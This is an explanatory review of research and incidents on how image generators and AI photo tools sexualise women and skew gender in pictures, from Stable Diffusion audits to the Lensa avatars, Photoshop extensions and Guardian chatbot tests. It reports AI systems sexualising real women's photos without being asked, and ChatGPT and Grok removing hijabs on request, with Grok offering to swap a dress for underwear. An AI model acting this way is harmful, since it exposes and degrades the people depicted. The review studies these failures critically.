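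The blocked pictures probably make the Latin American scores too low. Colombia, Venezuela and Peru average 0.71. Assuming each of the 17 blocked pictures would have scored 1, the true average would be about 0.74 if the study left them out, or 0.82 if it counted them as zeros.

Ghosh and Caliskan also informally tested Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion designed to suppress inappropriate content. With it, women who had scored 0.6–0.8 scored 0.4–0.5, which was still higher than American women scored without it.

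### Explicit captions in the training data

Ghosh and Caliskan trace the pattern at least partly to Stable Diffusion's training data, the LAION image collections. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, had audited an early LAION collection, LAION-400M, which held about 414 million image-caption pairs from web pages. When they typed harmless words into its search page, "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all returned images from pornographic sites, as did "big" and "small".

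The search engine, which used CLIP to match words to images, could have been at fault. To check, Birhane and colleagues searched the captions directly. They took every entry whose caption contained a given word and counted how many had at least one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" or "hot", in the caption or web address.

| Word in the caption | Entries | Share with a listed term | Of these, labelled NSFW by LAION |
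|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (a word for South Asians) | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.5% | 9.9% |

LAION had said that less than 1% of the collection was NSFW. Birhane and colleagues took the last column as a sign that LAION's NSFW labels, which also came from CLIP, were unreliable. But their count may be too high. If it matched parts of words, "hot" would also have matched "photo" and "hotel", both common in web addresses. They also found harmless images with obscene captions. They did not run the count for "American" or "British", so it doesn't show how much worse the results for "Latina" are than those for a Western nationality.

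*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower figure from a 2022 Bloomberg report, which found explicit terms in 20% of the captions for "Latina" in Stable Diffusion's training data. The figures do not necessarily conflict, because Birhane and colleagues also counted web addresses and examined a smaller, earlier dataset. A later audit, *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), compared LAION-400M with the larger LAION-2B and found that sexually explicit content tended to appear alongside hateful and aggressive language.

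Explicit captions could have this effect even if most photographs of Latin American women online are ordinary. Someone who posts a holiday photograph of a Colombian friend has little reason to write "Latina" under it, whereas pornographic sites use such words as categories. A generator would then learn the word largely from sexualised pictures.

In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) gave ten versions of Stable Diffusion openly sexual prompts that did not mention race. White people were the largest group in the results, at 41.1%, and together with Asian people they made up the majority. Only 7.9% were Black, so the generators did not simply associate nudity with women of colour. Ghosh and Caliskan's prompts asked for a nationality rather than nudity, and the images for some nationalities were sexualised.

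But the captions do not fully explain the scores. "Desi" had a larger share of explicit terms than "Latina", but Indian women scored only 0.39. A search for "Asian" also returned pornography, but Japanese women had the lowest score in the table. The prompts also used "from Colombia" and "from India", not "Latina" or "Desi", so any influence from those captions would have to be indirect.

Automated filters had also removed unsafe images from the version of LAION-5B used to train Stable Diffusion 2.1. Like the filters OpenAI used for DALL·E 2, these presumably targeted nudity more than tight clothes and suggestive poses. That would fit the results, since the pictures scored as "sexy". None of these studies ran the best test, which would be to train one generator with the explicit image-text pairs and another without them, then prompt both for a picture of a woman from Colombia.

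### Sexual associations in CLIP

CLIP is another possible source of the pattern. LAION-400M kept only image-text pairs that CLIP scored as a good enough match, and Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder to interpret prompts. If CLIP associates women with sex, this could affect both which pictures were kept for training and how the prompt is interpreted.

Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested nine CLIP models for such associations. Eight came from OpenAI, and the ninth had learned from LAION-400M. The researchers collected pictures of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google Images, 20 for each gender and profession, and excluded any that were sexually suggestive. They then measured how well each picture matched two sets of phrases. One set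 described a sexual partner, as in "person to kiss" or "person to undress". The other named the profession, as in "physician" or "surgeon". For each picture they calculated

s = average similarity to the sexual phrases − average similarity to the professional phrases

and compared the women's pictures with the men's:

d = (average s for women − average s for men) / standard deviation of s

A positive d means the women's pictures are more closely associated with the sexual phrases than the men's. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For chief executives, d was significant in eight of the nine models and reached 1.20. It was significant in seven models for doctors but in only three for scientists.

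The model trained on LAION-400M showed the effect for all three professions (0.62 for scientists, 0.86 for doctors and 0.89 for executives). The OpenAI model whose text encoder is part of Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed none for scientists (−0.07) but a strong one for doctors (1.11) and a moderate one for executives (0.68).

These measures are relative, so CLIP may still have matched every picture of a female doctor more closely to "physician" than to any sexual phrase. With 20 pictures in each group, other differences between the women's and men's photographs, such as age or smiles, could also have contributed. The results went in the same direction for most models and both professions, which makes the finding fairly solid for doctors and executives, but it isn't evidence about nationality.

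In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues used standardised photographs of ten white women who posed with various expressions, once in a black shirt and once in a black bra. Seven of the nine models associated anger more strongly with the clothed pictures, although the women had been told to show the same emotion in both. Maps of the areas CLIP relied on to recognise an emotion covered only the face in the clothed pictures, but the face and chest in the bra pictures. A captioning program built on CLIP used less than half as many emotion words for the women in bras.

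Wolfe and colleagues also found that image generators sexualised teenage girls far more often than boys in response to plain prompts.

The experiments with photographs tested how CLIP represents pictures, but Stable Diffusion uses only the part of CLIP that handles text. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) comes closer to testing how text becomes a picture. Its method, called inversion, adjusts an image until CLIP scores it as a good match for a given text. A second CLIP model classified all 100 images produced for "a successful student in university" as men. When the word "female" was added to the phrase, it classified all 100 as women, and some of the images showed partial nudity. Inversion uses no image generator, so the nudity must have come from CLIP's own associations. But the images are crude, and they do not show how much these associations affect Stable Diffusion's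 finished pictures.

### Errors of the NSFW classifiers

The main objection to the "sexy" scores is that NSFW classifiers flag women more readily than men, as Leu and colleagues found. Doh and colleagues cite a 2023 Guardian investigation with a similar result. If the classifier scores a woman's bare shoulders as sexual and a man's as neutral, its scores will show a gender gap even when the pictures are equally revealing.

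Ghosh and Caliskan reply that their classifier instead flags too few pictures. Wolfe and colleagues had compared it with two human coders on 200 pictures, half from a prompt for a female subject and half from a matching prompt for a male one, and it flagged fewer than either coder. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.86 for all three raters together, and 0.79 and 0.73 for the classifier paired with each coder.

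This reply does not rule out bias against women, because a classifier can flag too few pictures overall and still wrongly flag women more often than men. Suppose it misses 30% of sexualised pictures and wrongly flags 10% of ordinary pictures of women but no ordinary pictures of men. Out of 100 pictures of women, half of them sexualised, it would flag 35 correctly and 5 wrongly. The total of 40 is lower than the 50 that accurate coders would flag, even though all the wrongly flagged pictures are of women.

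A high alpha in the test by Wolfe and colleagues does not rule out that the classifier partly relied on gender. Most of the sexualised pictures were of female subjects, so such a classifier would often have agreed with the coders. The paper does not give separate error rates for the two genders. The pictures also came from VQGAN-CLIP, an older generator, and the two coders were members of the research team.

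Comparisons among women provide a better answer, because a classifier that adds the same amount to every woman's score doesn't change the gap between Venezuelan and British women. To explain that gap, the classifier would need a particular bias against pictures of Latin American women. A bias against darker skin or non-European faces doesn't fit, because Ethiopian and Japanese women had the lowest scores. The classifier may have reacted to the framing, since a picture that includes the upper body shows more skin than a headshot. But every prompt asked for the same front-facing photo, so a generator that shows the bodies of Colombian women and only the faces of British women is treating them differently.

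The safety filter, a separate program, also blocked many of the Latin American pictures, and the researchers saw the difference themselves. Their own observation is weaker evidence than ratings of every picture by several people who don't know the prompts. The pictures are public, so others could still collect such ratings.

The study's finding about Latin American women is more reliable than its finding about women in general, because the gap between men (0.04) and women (0.26) is small enough that the classifier's bias could account for much of it.

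### Stable Diffusion 3.5 compared with 2.1

In January 2026 Doh and colleagues published a comparison of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a newer version, 3.5 Medium. They generated 13,200 pictures with each, using prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Black woman". The prompts covered two genders, three racial categories (Asian, Black and White) and ten adjectives, from "attractive" to "untrustworthy". A neutral set of prompts had no adjective.

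The researchers observed that women appeared with bare necks and shoulders and low necklines more often than men in both versions, regardless of the adjective. They ran the same NSFW classifier Ghosh and Caliskan had used, and it also flagged women more often than men in both versions. They acknowledge that such classifiers may be biased against women. They had no human ratings of sexualisation, so this bias may have affected the classifier result, though the result is consistent with their own observations.

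The newer version also made women more attractive by default. To measure this, Doh and colleagues calculated

L = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

for the faces that each prompt produced. Here "attractive" simply means what the generator drew when a prompt contained that word, so the measure needs no outside standard of beauty. A positive L means that the faces are closer to the attractive set. In version 2.1, faces from neutral prompts leaned towards the unattractive set. In 3.5, women's neutral faces were closer to the attractive set and men's to the unattractive set, when CLIP supplied the distances. With ArcFace, a face-recognition program, a related measure moved most groups towards the attractive set, but women further than men. People of both genders also looked younger than in version 2.1.

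Prettier faces and more sexualised pictures may have a common cause, although a prettier face does not necessarily make a picture more sexualised. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, has not disclosed the training data for version 3.5, but its documentation describes using NSFW classifiers to remove sexual images and ranking images by aesthetic quality. Doh and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection narrows the range of faces. This is plausible, because a program that ranks pictures by appeal may well score young women with make-up higher. But the architecture and the captions also changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the ranking.

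Doh and colleagues also tested software that labels gender. One program, DeepFace, recognised 99.6% of the neutral men from version 2.1 as men but only 51.1% of the neutral women as women. It recognised 68.7% of the women when the prompt included "happy" and 11.3% when it included "unhappy". An audit that used DeepFace to pick out the women would miss many of the plainer or sadder ones, and could then overestimate how glamorous or sexualised the women are. Doh and colleagues avoided this by taking the gender from the prompt, as Ghosh and Caliskan had done.

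### Ratings by people

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, November 2025) reports a different result. The researchers recruited 60 social media users in the UK, seeking women and non-binary people, and showed them 1,200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. F-Lite is made by Freepik, and its developers say it was trained only on safe-for-work images. Three people rated each picture from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work).

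About 22% of the ratings fell in the upper half of the scale, though none of the prompts asked for sexual content. The two generators did not differ significantly, so training only on safe images did not prevent sexualised output. The raters agreed only moderately about which pictures were sexualised (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The prompts described people with positive, negative or neutral words supplied by the language model GPT-4. Dinkar and colleagues report that neutral prompts for women received significantly lower NSFW ratings than several other conditions, including negative prompts for women and both positive and negative prompts for men. The difference from neutral prompts for men was 0.05 points and not significant. By this measure, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite did not sexualise women more than men when the description was neutral.

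The direction of these differences is hard to verify because the tables list the difference between each pair of conditions but not the average rating for either, and they don't state which was subtracted from which. If the subtraction ran the other way, neutral prompts for women would have received the higher ratings. In either case, neutral prompts for women and neutral prompts for men received nearly equal ratings.

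| | Ghosh and Caliskan | Doh and colleagues | Dinkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite |
| Type of picture | Front-facing photo | Front photo | Full-length photo |
| Details in the prompt | Continent or country | Race, with or without an adjective | A feature or quality, such as "narrow lips" |
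| Measure | NSFW classifier | NSFW classifier and the researchers' observations | Ratings by 60 people |
| Women compared with men | More sexualised | More sexualised | About equal for neutral prompts |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how sexualisation was measured. If the classifier exaggerates the sexualisation of women, replacing it with human raters should narrow the gap. The raters' question also combined nudity with sexualisation, so a picture of a bare-chested man could get a high rating from a person for nudity but a low "sexy" score from a classifier that is more lenient with men.

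"Neutral" also means different things in the two newer studies. Doh and colleagues use it for prompts with no added adjective, such as "Front photo of a White woman". Dinkar and colleagues used words that GPT-4 had classed as neutral, including "casual", "formal", "modest" and "curvy". Including "formal" or "modest" in a prompt effectively requests more clothing, which leaves less for the generator to fill in. Their negative words included "flabby" and "overweight", which describe the body and may prompt the generator to show bare skin. This could explain why negative prompts led to higher NSFW ratings for both men and women in their study.

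The full-length format could have made the images look more or less sexualised. It shows more of the body than a portrait does, but it also shows the clothes, whereas a close portrait of a woman in a strapless dress may make her look naked.

Neither newer study tested the gap between nationalities. Dinkar and colleagues named no countries, and their raters put 86.5% of the people in the three lightest of six skin types. Doh and colleagues had no Latin American category, and their "Asian" prompts produced only faces that looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese. The two studies therefore cannot show whether Stable Diffusion 3.5 still sexualises women from Venezuela or Colombia more than women from Britain.

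## Avatar apps and photo editors that changed women's clothing

The Stable Diffusion studies looked at generated women, but since 2022 several products have applied similar generators to photographs of real women and returned pictures that showed more of their bodies. The best-known cases involve Lensa, an app that turns selfies into illustrated portraits, and tools that extend a photograph beyond its original frame. Nobody in these cases asked for revealing clothes, unlike people who request sexual deepfakes, such as the users in Dawn's *Grok AI being used to 'digitally remove women's clothing'* (2026) who told the chatbot Grok to put women in bikinis.

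### Lensa's avatars

Prisma Labs, the company behind Lensa, added "magic avatars" to the app in November 2022. *Avatars Gone Wild* explains that users uploaded 10 to 20 photos of themselves and chose a gender. The app then used Stable Diffusion to produce portraits in fantasy, comic-book and other styles. Fifty portraits cost $3.99 on top of a subscription. Lensa's terms of service prohibited nudes.

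Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter who describes herself as an Asian woman, tried the app and wrote about it for MIT Technology Review (2022). Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless and another 14 showed her in extremely skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. Many looked like generic Asian women from anime or video games, and she could not recognise herself in them. Her colleagues had received avatars styled as astronauts, warriors and album covers. When she told the app that she was male, her avatars wore clothes, looked assertive and resembled her.

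With 30 sexualised pictures in 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 40%, but this range is based on one woman's photos and can't be generalised to all women or to Asian women. Other accounts also describe sexualised avatars but don't give counts. Popular Science's *The good and the bad of Lensa's AI portraits* quotes the writer Mia Mercado, who is half white and half Filipina. Most of her avatars showed "an ambiguously Asian woman", often with a large chest. According to The Hustle's *Why is this AI app undressing female users without their consent?*, women got sexualised pictures even when they uploaded only headshots or asked the app to depict them as men. The claim about asking to be depicted as men conflicts with Heikkilä's experience. Women with unremarkable avatars also had less reason to post about them.

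Heikkilä's results with the male setting suggest that her face wasn't the cause. She thought the app probably used different prompts for men and women. Prisma Labs may have written more suggestive prompts for women, or the prompts may have differed only in the word "woman" or "man". That difference could have been enough, since Ghosh and Caliskan found higher "sexy" scores for women with prompts that were otherwise identical. Lensa's prompts are hidden, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

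Her results seem to conflict with Ghosh and Caliskan's finding that Japanese women had the lowest "sexy" score of the 11 nationalities in their table. The style of the pictures may explain the difference, though nobody seems to have tested this. Ghosh and Caliskan asked for front-facing photos, while Lensa produced illustrations, and the generator may have learned more sexualised versions of Asian women from anime and game art than from photographs.

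Prisma Labs replied that people of all genders face "sporadic sexualization". "Sporadic" is a poor description of 30 pictures in 100, though the average over all users may have been lower. Heikkilä blamed both the sexual content in Stable Diffusion's training data and the company's decisions. Ryan Steed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who has studied bias in image generators, told her that someone has to choose the data, build the model and decide whether to reduce its biases.

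### Georgie Purcell on Nine News

In January 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News used a photograph of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian state parliament, in a story about duck hunting. Purcell had worn a dress, but the published picture showed her in a tank top that exposed her midriff, according to *Nine was slammed for 'AI editing' a Victorian MP's dress* (Thomson, 2024). Purcell also complained that the picture had enlarged her bust, and said she couldn't imagine this happening to a male MP.

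Hugh Nailon, the director of Nine News in Melbourne, apologised. In a statement printed in The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine's photo-editing excuse* (2024), he said the graphics department had found the image online and resized it, and that "automation by Photoshop" had created an image that did not match the original. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, responded that any changes "would have required human intervention and approval".

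Several news outlets treated Adobe's statement as a rebuttal. Cam Wilson of the Australian news site Crikey argued that both statements could be true, which seems right. An employee could have run the tool and approved the bare midriff it added. Purcell accepted the apology but still questioned the approval. She told the broadcaster ABC, as The Journal reported, that staff would have noticed a crop top on Jacinta Allan, the state's premier.

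### How a tool extends a photograph

Photoshop's Generative Expand and Generative Fill can extend a picture beyond its edges. The user places the photograph on a larger canvas, and the software fills the blank area. A typical diffusion model does this in the same steps it uses to make a whole picture, but the visible part of the photograph guides each step, so the new fabric, skin and light match the original where they meet.

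The tool works only from the part of the photograph it receives. If someone has cropped a full-length portrait at the chest, the software has no way to look up the missing half. In mathematical terms, it draws a sample from

P(missing part | visible part)

the range of lower halves that its training makes likely for that upper half. A dress, a skirt and top or a pair of shorts might all fit the same neckline. The user can add a text prompt to narrow the range, but otherwise the choice of clothes comes from learned patterns.

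The software has to invent more of the image when the original photo is cropped more tightly. Thomson, a visual communication researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, explained that when a picture shows Purcell from head to hips, the software extends the dress. When the picture stops at the neck or mid-torso, the results can vary far more, and some could plausibly show a bare midriff.

Wilson tested Photoshop's suggestions using a fresh installation and a new account. He used photographs of Purcell and five party leaders (three men and two women), cropped just below the chest. He asked Generative Fill to extend each picture downwards, left the text prompt blank and looked only at the first three versions it offered.

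Purcell appeared in what looked like bikini briefs or tiny shorts. Pauline Hanson, photographed in parliament, got a short dress, and her Facebook portrait gained a bare midriff and sports tights. Allan's professional headshot became a picture of her in briefs. The only photograph of a woman that produced trousers showed Allan in a blouse. The men in suits always got matching suits, and the men in T-shirts got jeans or other full-length trousers.

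Wilson called the experiment "far from scientific", and it covered only six people. He also noted that a formal suit jacket leaves almost no choice of trousers, while a blouse could go with many things. The men in T-shirts are therefore a better comparison, because a T-shirt goes with nearly as many things as a blouse, and the software still gave them full-length trousers. The test supports Nine's account that the software could have produced the bare midriff without being asked to, but it is too small to show how often that happens.

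Photoshop offers three versions at a time for the user to accept or reject, so even a modest tendency to generate revealing clothes would often be visible. If each version had a 20% chance of showing them, and the three were independent, at least one would do so in 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488).

The complaint about Purcell's bust remains unresolved. A reader familiar with the software objected in a comment under Wilson's article that Generative Fill changes only the blank area and a narrow strip where it meets the photograph, so it could not have enlarged a bust elsewhere in the picture. If Nine's crop ended above the bust, the tool would have had to generate it. But Wilson believed he had used the same crop as Nine, and said his photographs ended just below the chest. If Nine's did too, extending the picture would not fully explain the change.

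Explicit captions like those in Stable Diffusion's training data are also unlikely to explain Photoshop's suggestions. In a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database, Adobe said that its Firefly models power both tools and were trained on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed content and work whose copyright has expired. The reader offered a plausible explanation, which is that stock photographs mainly serve advertisers, who often prefer women in skimpy outfits. Raters also found sexualised pictures among F-Lite's outputs, although its training data was reportedly safe for work.

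Adobe says it considered the risk of amplifying bias before it launched Firefly. Its article *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* shows a grid of adults of many ages and ethnicities, all generated from the prompt "portrait of a human being". But a generator that produces varied faces can still show a female politician in briefs when it extends her headshot.

### Elizabeth Laraki's conference portrait

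In October 2024 Elizabeth Laraki, a designer who had worked at Google and Facebook, saw her portrait in an advertisement for Upscale Conf, a conference where she was due to speak about AI and design. Her blouse was open further than in the original photograph and showed a hint of a bra that had not been there. Her shirt pockets had also disappeared, according to NDTV's *Unbuttoned Blouse, Made-Up Bra* (2024).

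Mashable's *'Edited Photo To Unbutton My Blouse'* (2024) describes how the edit happened. Laraki had sent the organisers a vertical photo, which a designer cropped to a square for the website. The person who ran the conference's social media did not have the original, so they asked an AI tool to make the square version taller for the advertisement. To fill the new space, the tool had to generate a lower chest and the front of a blouse.

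The missing pockets fit this explanation. A person who wanted to make the portrait more suggestive would have had little reason to remove them, but software working from a crop without the lower part of the shirt could easily have left them out. One commenter thought that Laraki's pendant and some of the buttons had changed too. If these were inside the square crop, the tool must also have redrawn part of the existing photo.

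The organisers apologised and quickly replaced the picture. The tool's maker has given no explanation because its identity is not public, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 820* lists the developer as unknown. PRINT's *The Upscale Conf by Freepik Unmasks the Many Faces of AI* identifies Freepik, which makes image generators, as the company that ran the conference, but that does not show that the tool was Freepik's. Only one result has been published. Laraki concluded that the AI "believed" women's shirts should be further unbuttoned, but other attempts with the same crop might have produced a closed blouse, and nobody has reported running the tool on a similar photograph of a man.

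### Headshot apps that remove the hijab

Photo tools were still changing people's appearance without being asked in 2026, although the recent reports concern features other than clothing. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) describes how AI editing removed the signs of Rhiannon Morgan's rare skin condition from a workplace photograph of her. BBC Wales then found that several AI tools removed visible differences from people's pictures.

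In a larger test, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Practice Source names as Moazzam, uploaded photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), she reported that 22 of them removed the hijab entirely and generated hair in its place. The other three gave inconsistent results and sometimes kept a distorted or partial hijab.

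The services showed the women with their hair uncovered, a look more typical of Western business portraits. This is closer to a Western default, and it is not sexualisation in the sense used for the NSFW scores. But the women had chosen to cover their hair, so they might well experience the result as exposure, which an NSFW classifier would not detect.

### The hijab and the dress

In September 2026 Julien Odoul, a French politician from the far-right National Rally, shared an edited photograph of a real Muslim woman on X. The original showed her crossing a street in a hijab and a long dress. In the altered version, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), her hair was uncovered and she wore a sleeveless top and trousers. It is unclear which software produced the edit or whether Odoul made it himself.

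The post prompted the Guardian to test four AI assistants and publish the results on 1 October 2026. Its reporter Johana Bhuiyan asked them to remove a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman, and made other requests involving a Sikh man's turban, a Catholic nun's habit and a woman's dress. The table is based on *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026), which describes the Guardian's report.

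| Assistant | Hijab | Turban | Nun's habit | Dress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Removed | Removed | Removed | Refused |
| Grok | Removed | No result given | No result given | Refused |
| Gemini | Refused at first, later removed | Refused at first, later removed | Removed | No result given |
| Claude | Has no image editor; replied that it would refuse | No result given | No result given | No result given |

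When the Guardian asked about the difference, ChatGPT answered that removing a hijab changes a head covering, whereas removing a dress would expose the body. Grok called removing the hijab a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". It refused to remove the dress but offered to change it to underwear. ChatGPT later accepted that exposing a woman's hair could violate her privacy or religious practice. These answers don't reliably show which rules the companies had set, because a chatbot can produce a plausible reason for its behaviour after the fact. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

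ChatGPT and Grok treated nudity as the limit, which matches a common Western and secular idea of modesty in which a woman's breasts and hips are private but her hair is not. Many women who wear the hijab consider their hair private too, so the safeguard protects only part of what they want to keep covered. The habit and turban results suggest that the assistants treated religious dress in general as a matter of style, rather than singling out Islam.

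After the bikini scandal of January 2026, X announced restrictions on editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", which doesn't obviously cover removing a headscarf. Google's policy, as quoted by SmarterArticles, bans "non-consensual intimate imagery" and content that violates other people's rights, including privacy. The second ban could cover removing a hijab if the company chose to apply it that way. Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate told the Guardian that removing a Muslim woman's veil may not clearly break platform rules but is still harmful.

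One objection to the comparison is that removing a dress leaves a woman naked or in underwear, while removing a hijab leaves what many viewers would consider an ordinary portrait. A woman might also want to see a picture of herself without her headscarf. A closer comparison would ask the assistants to remove the same woman's cardigan or shorten her long skirt. If they made those edits as readily as they removed the hijab, that would be further evidence that they check only for nudity.

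The test was also very small. Neither Young nor Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) mentions repeated attempts. If an assistant complied on its only attempt, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate of compliance would run from 2.5% to 100%. The test shows that ChatGPT and Grok can remove a hijab on request, but not how often they will. Tech Times UK also stresses that the people in the pictures were AI-generated, so the assistants might respond differently to a photograph of a real woman.

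## Women and men at work in newer models, and the effect on viewers

Studies of generated pictures of people at work have used much larger samples than any study of avatar apps or photo editors. Some newer generators produce more images of women than their predecessors, while others have become more one-sided. The results often depend on the wording of the prompt or on the software that labels the pictures.

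### Successive versions of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion 1.5 (October 2022), 2.1 (December 2022) and XL (July 2023) all drew every flight attendant as a woman. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) generated 50 faces for each of ten jobs with each version. Two gender classifiers labelled the faces, and human annotators looked at those on which the classifiers disagreed. A generator that matched the American workforce, where 74.1% of flight attendants are women, would produce 50 women in a row less than once in a million attempts. Fifty faces from each version are much stronger evidence than the sets of four pictures that DALL·E 2 returned in 2022.

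| Share of women in the pictures | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight attendant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nurse | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cook | 44.9% | 28.3% | 0% |
| Pilot | 15.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Chef | 10.0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| CEO | 2.0% | 9.3% | 0% |

Version 1.5 drew a single gender for two of the ten jobs, and XL did so for eight. But later versions were less likely to produce sexual or violent pictures. Wu and colleagues collected 1,334 prompts that were likely to produce such images, most of them sexual. A safety filter flagged 20.9% of the results from version 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from XL.

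Most of those prompts asked for sexual content, so the decline is weak evidence of any change in sexualisation that nobody requested. One of the few that didn't was "Low-poly art by Bouguereau", which includes only a style and a painter known for his female figures. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 still generated nude women for it, while XL generated clothed figures in the requested style.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, repeated the comparison with 20 jobs and added Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They used five wordings per job, such as "a headshot of a librarian", and made 20 pictures per wording with each version, for a total of 8,000.

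| Version | Men in all pictures | Average distance from parity, per job | Women compared with the US workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | 27.1 points too few |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | 27.6 points too few |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | 31.2 points too few |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | 20.4 points too few |

Version 3 drew more women overall than version 1.5, mainly in jobs that women traditionally hold. Men made up 45% of its teachers, for example, down from between 76% and 83% in the earlier versions. But 98% of its pilots were men, up from between 80% and 88%. Because these changes roughly cancel out, the average distance from parity was almost the same as in 2022.

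Gupta and Brown report that men made up 35% to 41% of the nurses drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, whereas Wu and colleagues found that the same versions drew only female nurses. The prompts differed, but the labelling software may matter more. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which recognised only 51.1% of the women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women when Doh and colleagues tested it with neutral prompts. At that rate, DeepFace would label 49% of an all-female set of nurses as male.

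Some evidence suggests that DeepFace did better this time than in the test by Doh and colleagues. One of the two authors checked 50 random pictures and agreed with the software on 48. At the error rate in the earlier test, they would have disagreed on about 11. But a sample of 50 from 20 jobs contains only two or three nurses, and only one person checked it. The true share of men is probably lower than the table shows, and DeepFace may have made more errors with some versions than with others.

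Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five jobs, with 20 pictures of each. They report that 68.5% of the pictures showed men, against 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions in the same jobs. The 68.5% must be slightly wrong, because a percentage of 100 pictures has to be a whole number, and their results for the individual jobs average 70%. The comparison also favours GPT-image-1, because they chose the five jobs in which they judged Stable Diffusion to be most stereotyped. Still, GPT-image-1 drew 10 women among 40 programmers and firefighters, while the four Stable Diffusion versions drew 15 among 800, a difference too large to be due to chance. All 20 of GPT-image-1's construction workers were men.

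### Assistants and flight attendants

Few recent counts include the jobs from OpenAI's 2022 examples. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports that women made up 87.5% of the administrative assistants drawn by DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Cascade and Meta's Emu. In the United States, women hold 91.9% of jobs as secretaries and administrative assistants, according to the labour statistics that Kamali and colleagues used, so the pictures include a slightly larger share of men than the real workforce. Stable Diffusion's pictures of flight attendants showed no men and were further from the real workforce.

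Midjourney drew only women as assistants and flight attendants in the test by Kamali and colleagues, but it made just two pictures for each job. All these figures are counts of women and men and don't measure how the assistants and flight attendants were dressed or posed.

### Prompts that name no job

In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used 3,217 prompts about activities, places and objects as well as jobs. They made 200 pictures per prompt with each of five open generators and kept about 2.3 million that showed people of one recognisable gender. Women appeared in 88% of the pictures of baby care and 83% of those of shopping, but in only 8% for car maintenance and 3% for lawn mowing. Most office settings produced mainly men, though call centres and reception areas had comparatively high shares of women.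 The generators also drew mostly men for prompts about money or paid work in general.

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, left out the setting and asked for a portrait of "a person". They registered their hypotheses in advance and generated 1,344 pictures with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. They collected half in the first week of March 2025 and the rest four weeks later, so that a brief change in one product would be less likely to distort the results.

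Prompts for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a warm person or a competent person produced 576 of the pictures. Psychologists have found that people tend to associate warmth with women and competence with men. The first author coded the gender of each figure, and the second independently coded a fifth of the pictures and agreed every time.

| Share of women | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 | All three |
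|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 48.4% | 87.5% | 84.4% | 73.4% |
| "Warm person" | 45.3% | 81.3% | 87.5% | 71.4% |
| "Competent person" | 28.1% | 0% | 42.2% | 23.4% |

The team expected "person" to produce more men than women but found the opposite. Adding "warm" to the prompt made no significant difference, while adding "competent" raised the share of men from 26.6% to 76.6%. With Stable Diffusion XL, "competent" reduced the share of women from 87.5% to zero. That result is based on 64 pictures, so the true share could be as high as about 6%, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

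Weinmann and colleagues suggest that companies may have overcorrected for an earlier lack of women. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the word "color" made the generators more likely to draw women. A test without that word could distinguish between the two explanations, but they did not run one.

A year later, commercial products still differed in the people they depicted. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable. Women made up 93.7% of Gemini's figures and 29.4% of GPT's.

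| Share of women | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "A human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "An individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "A person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "Someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

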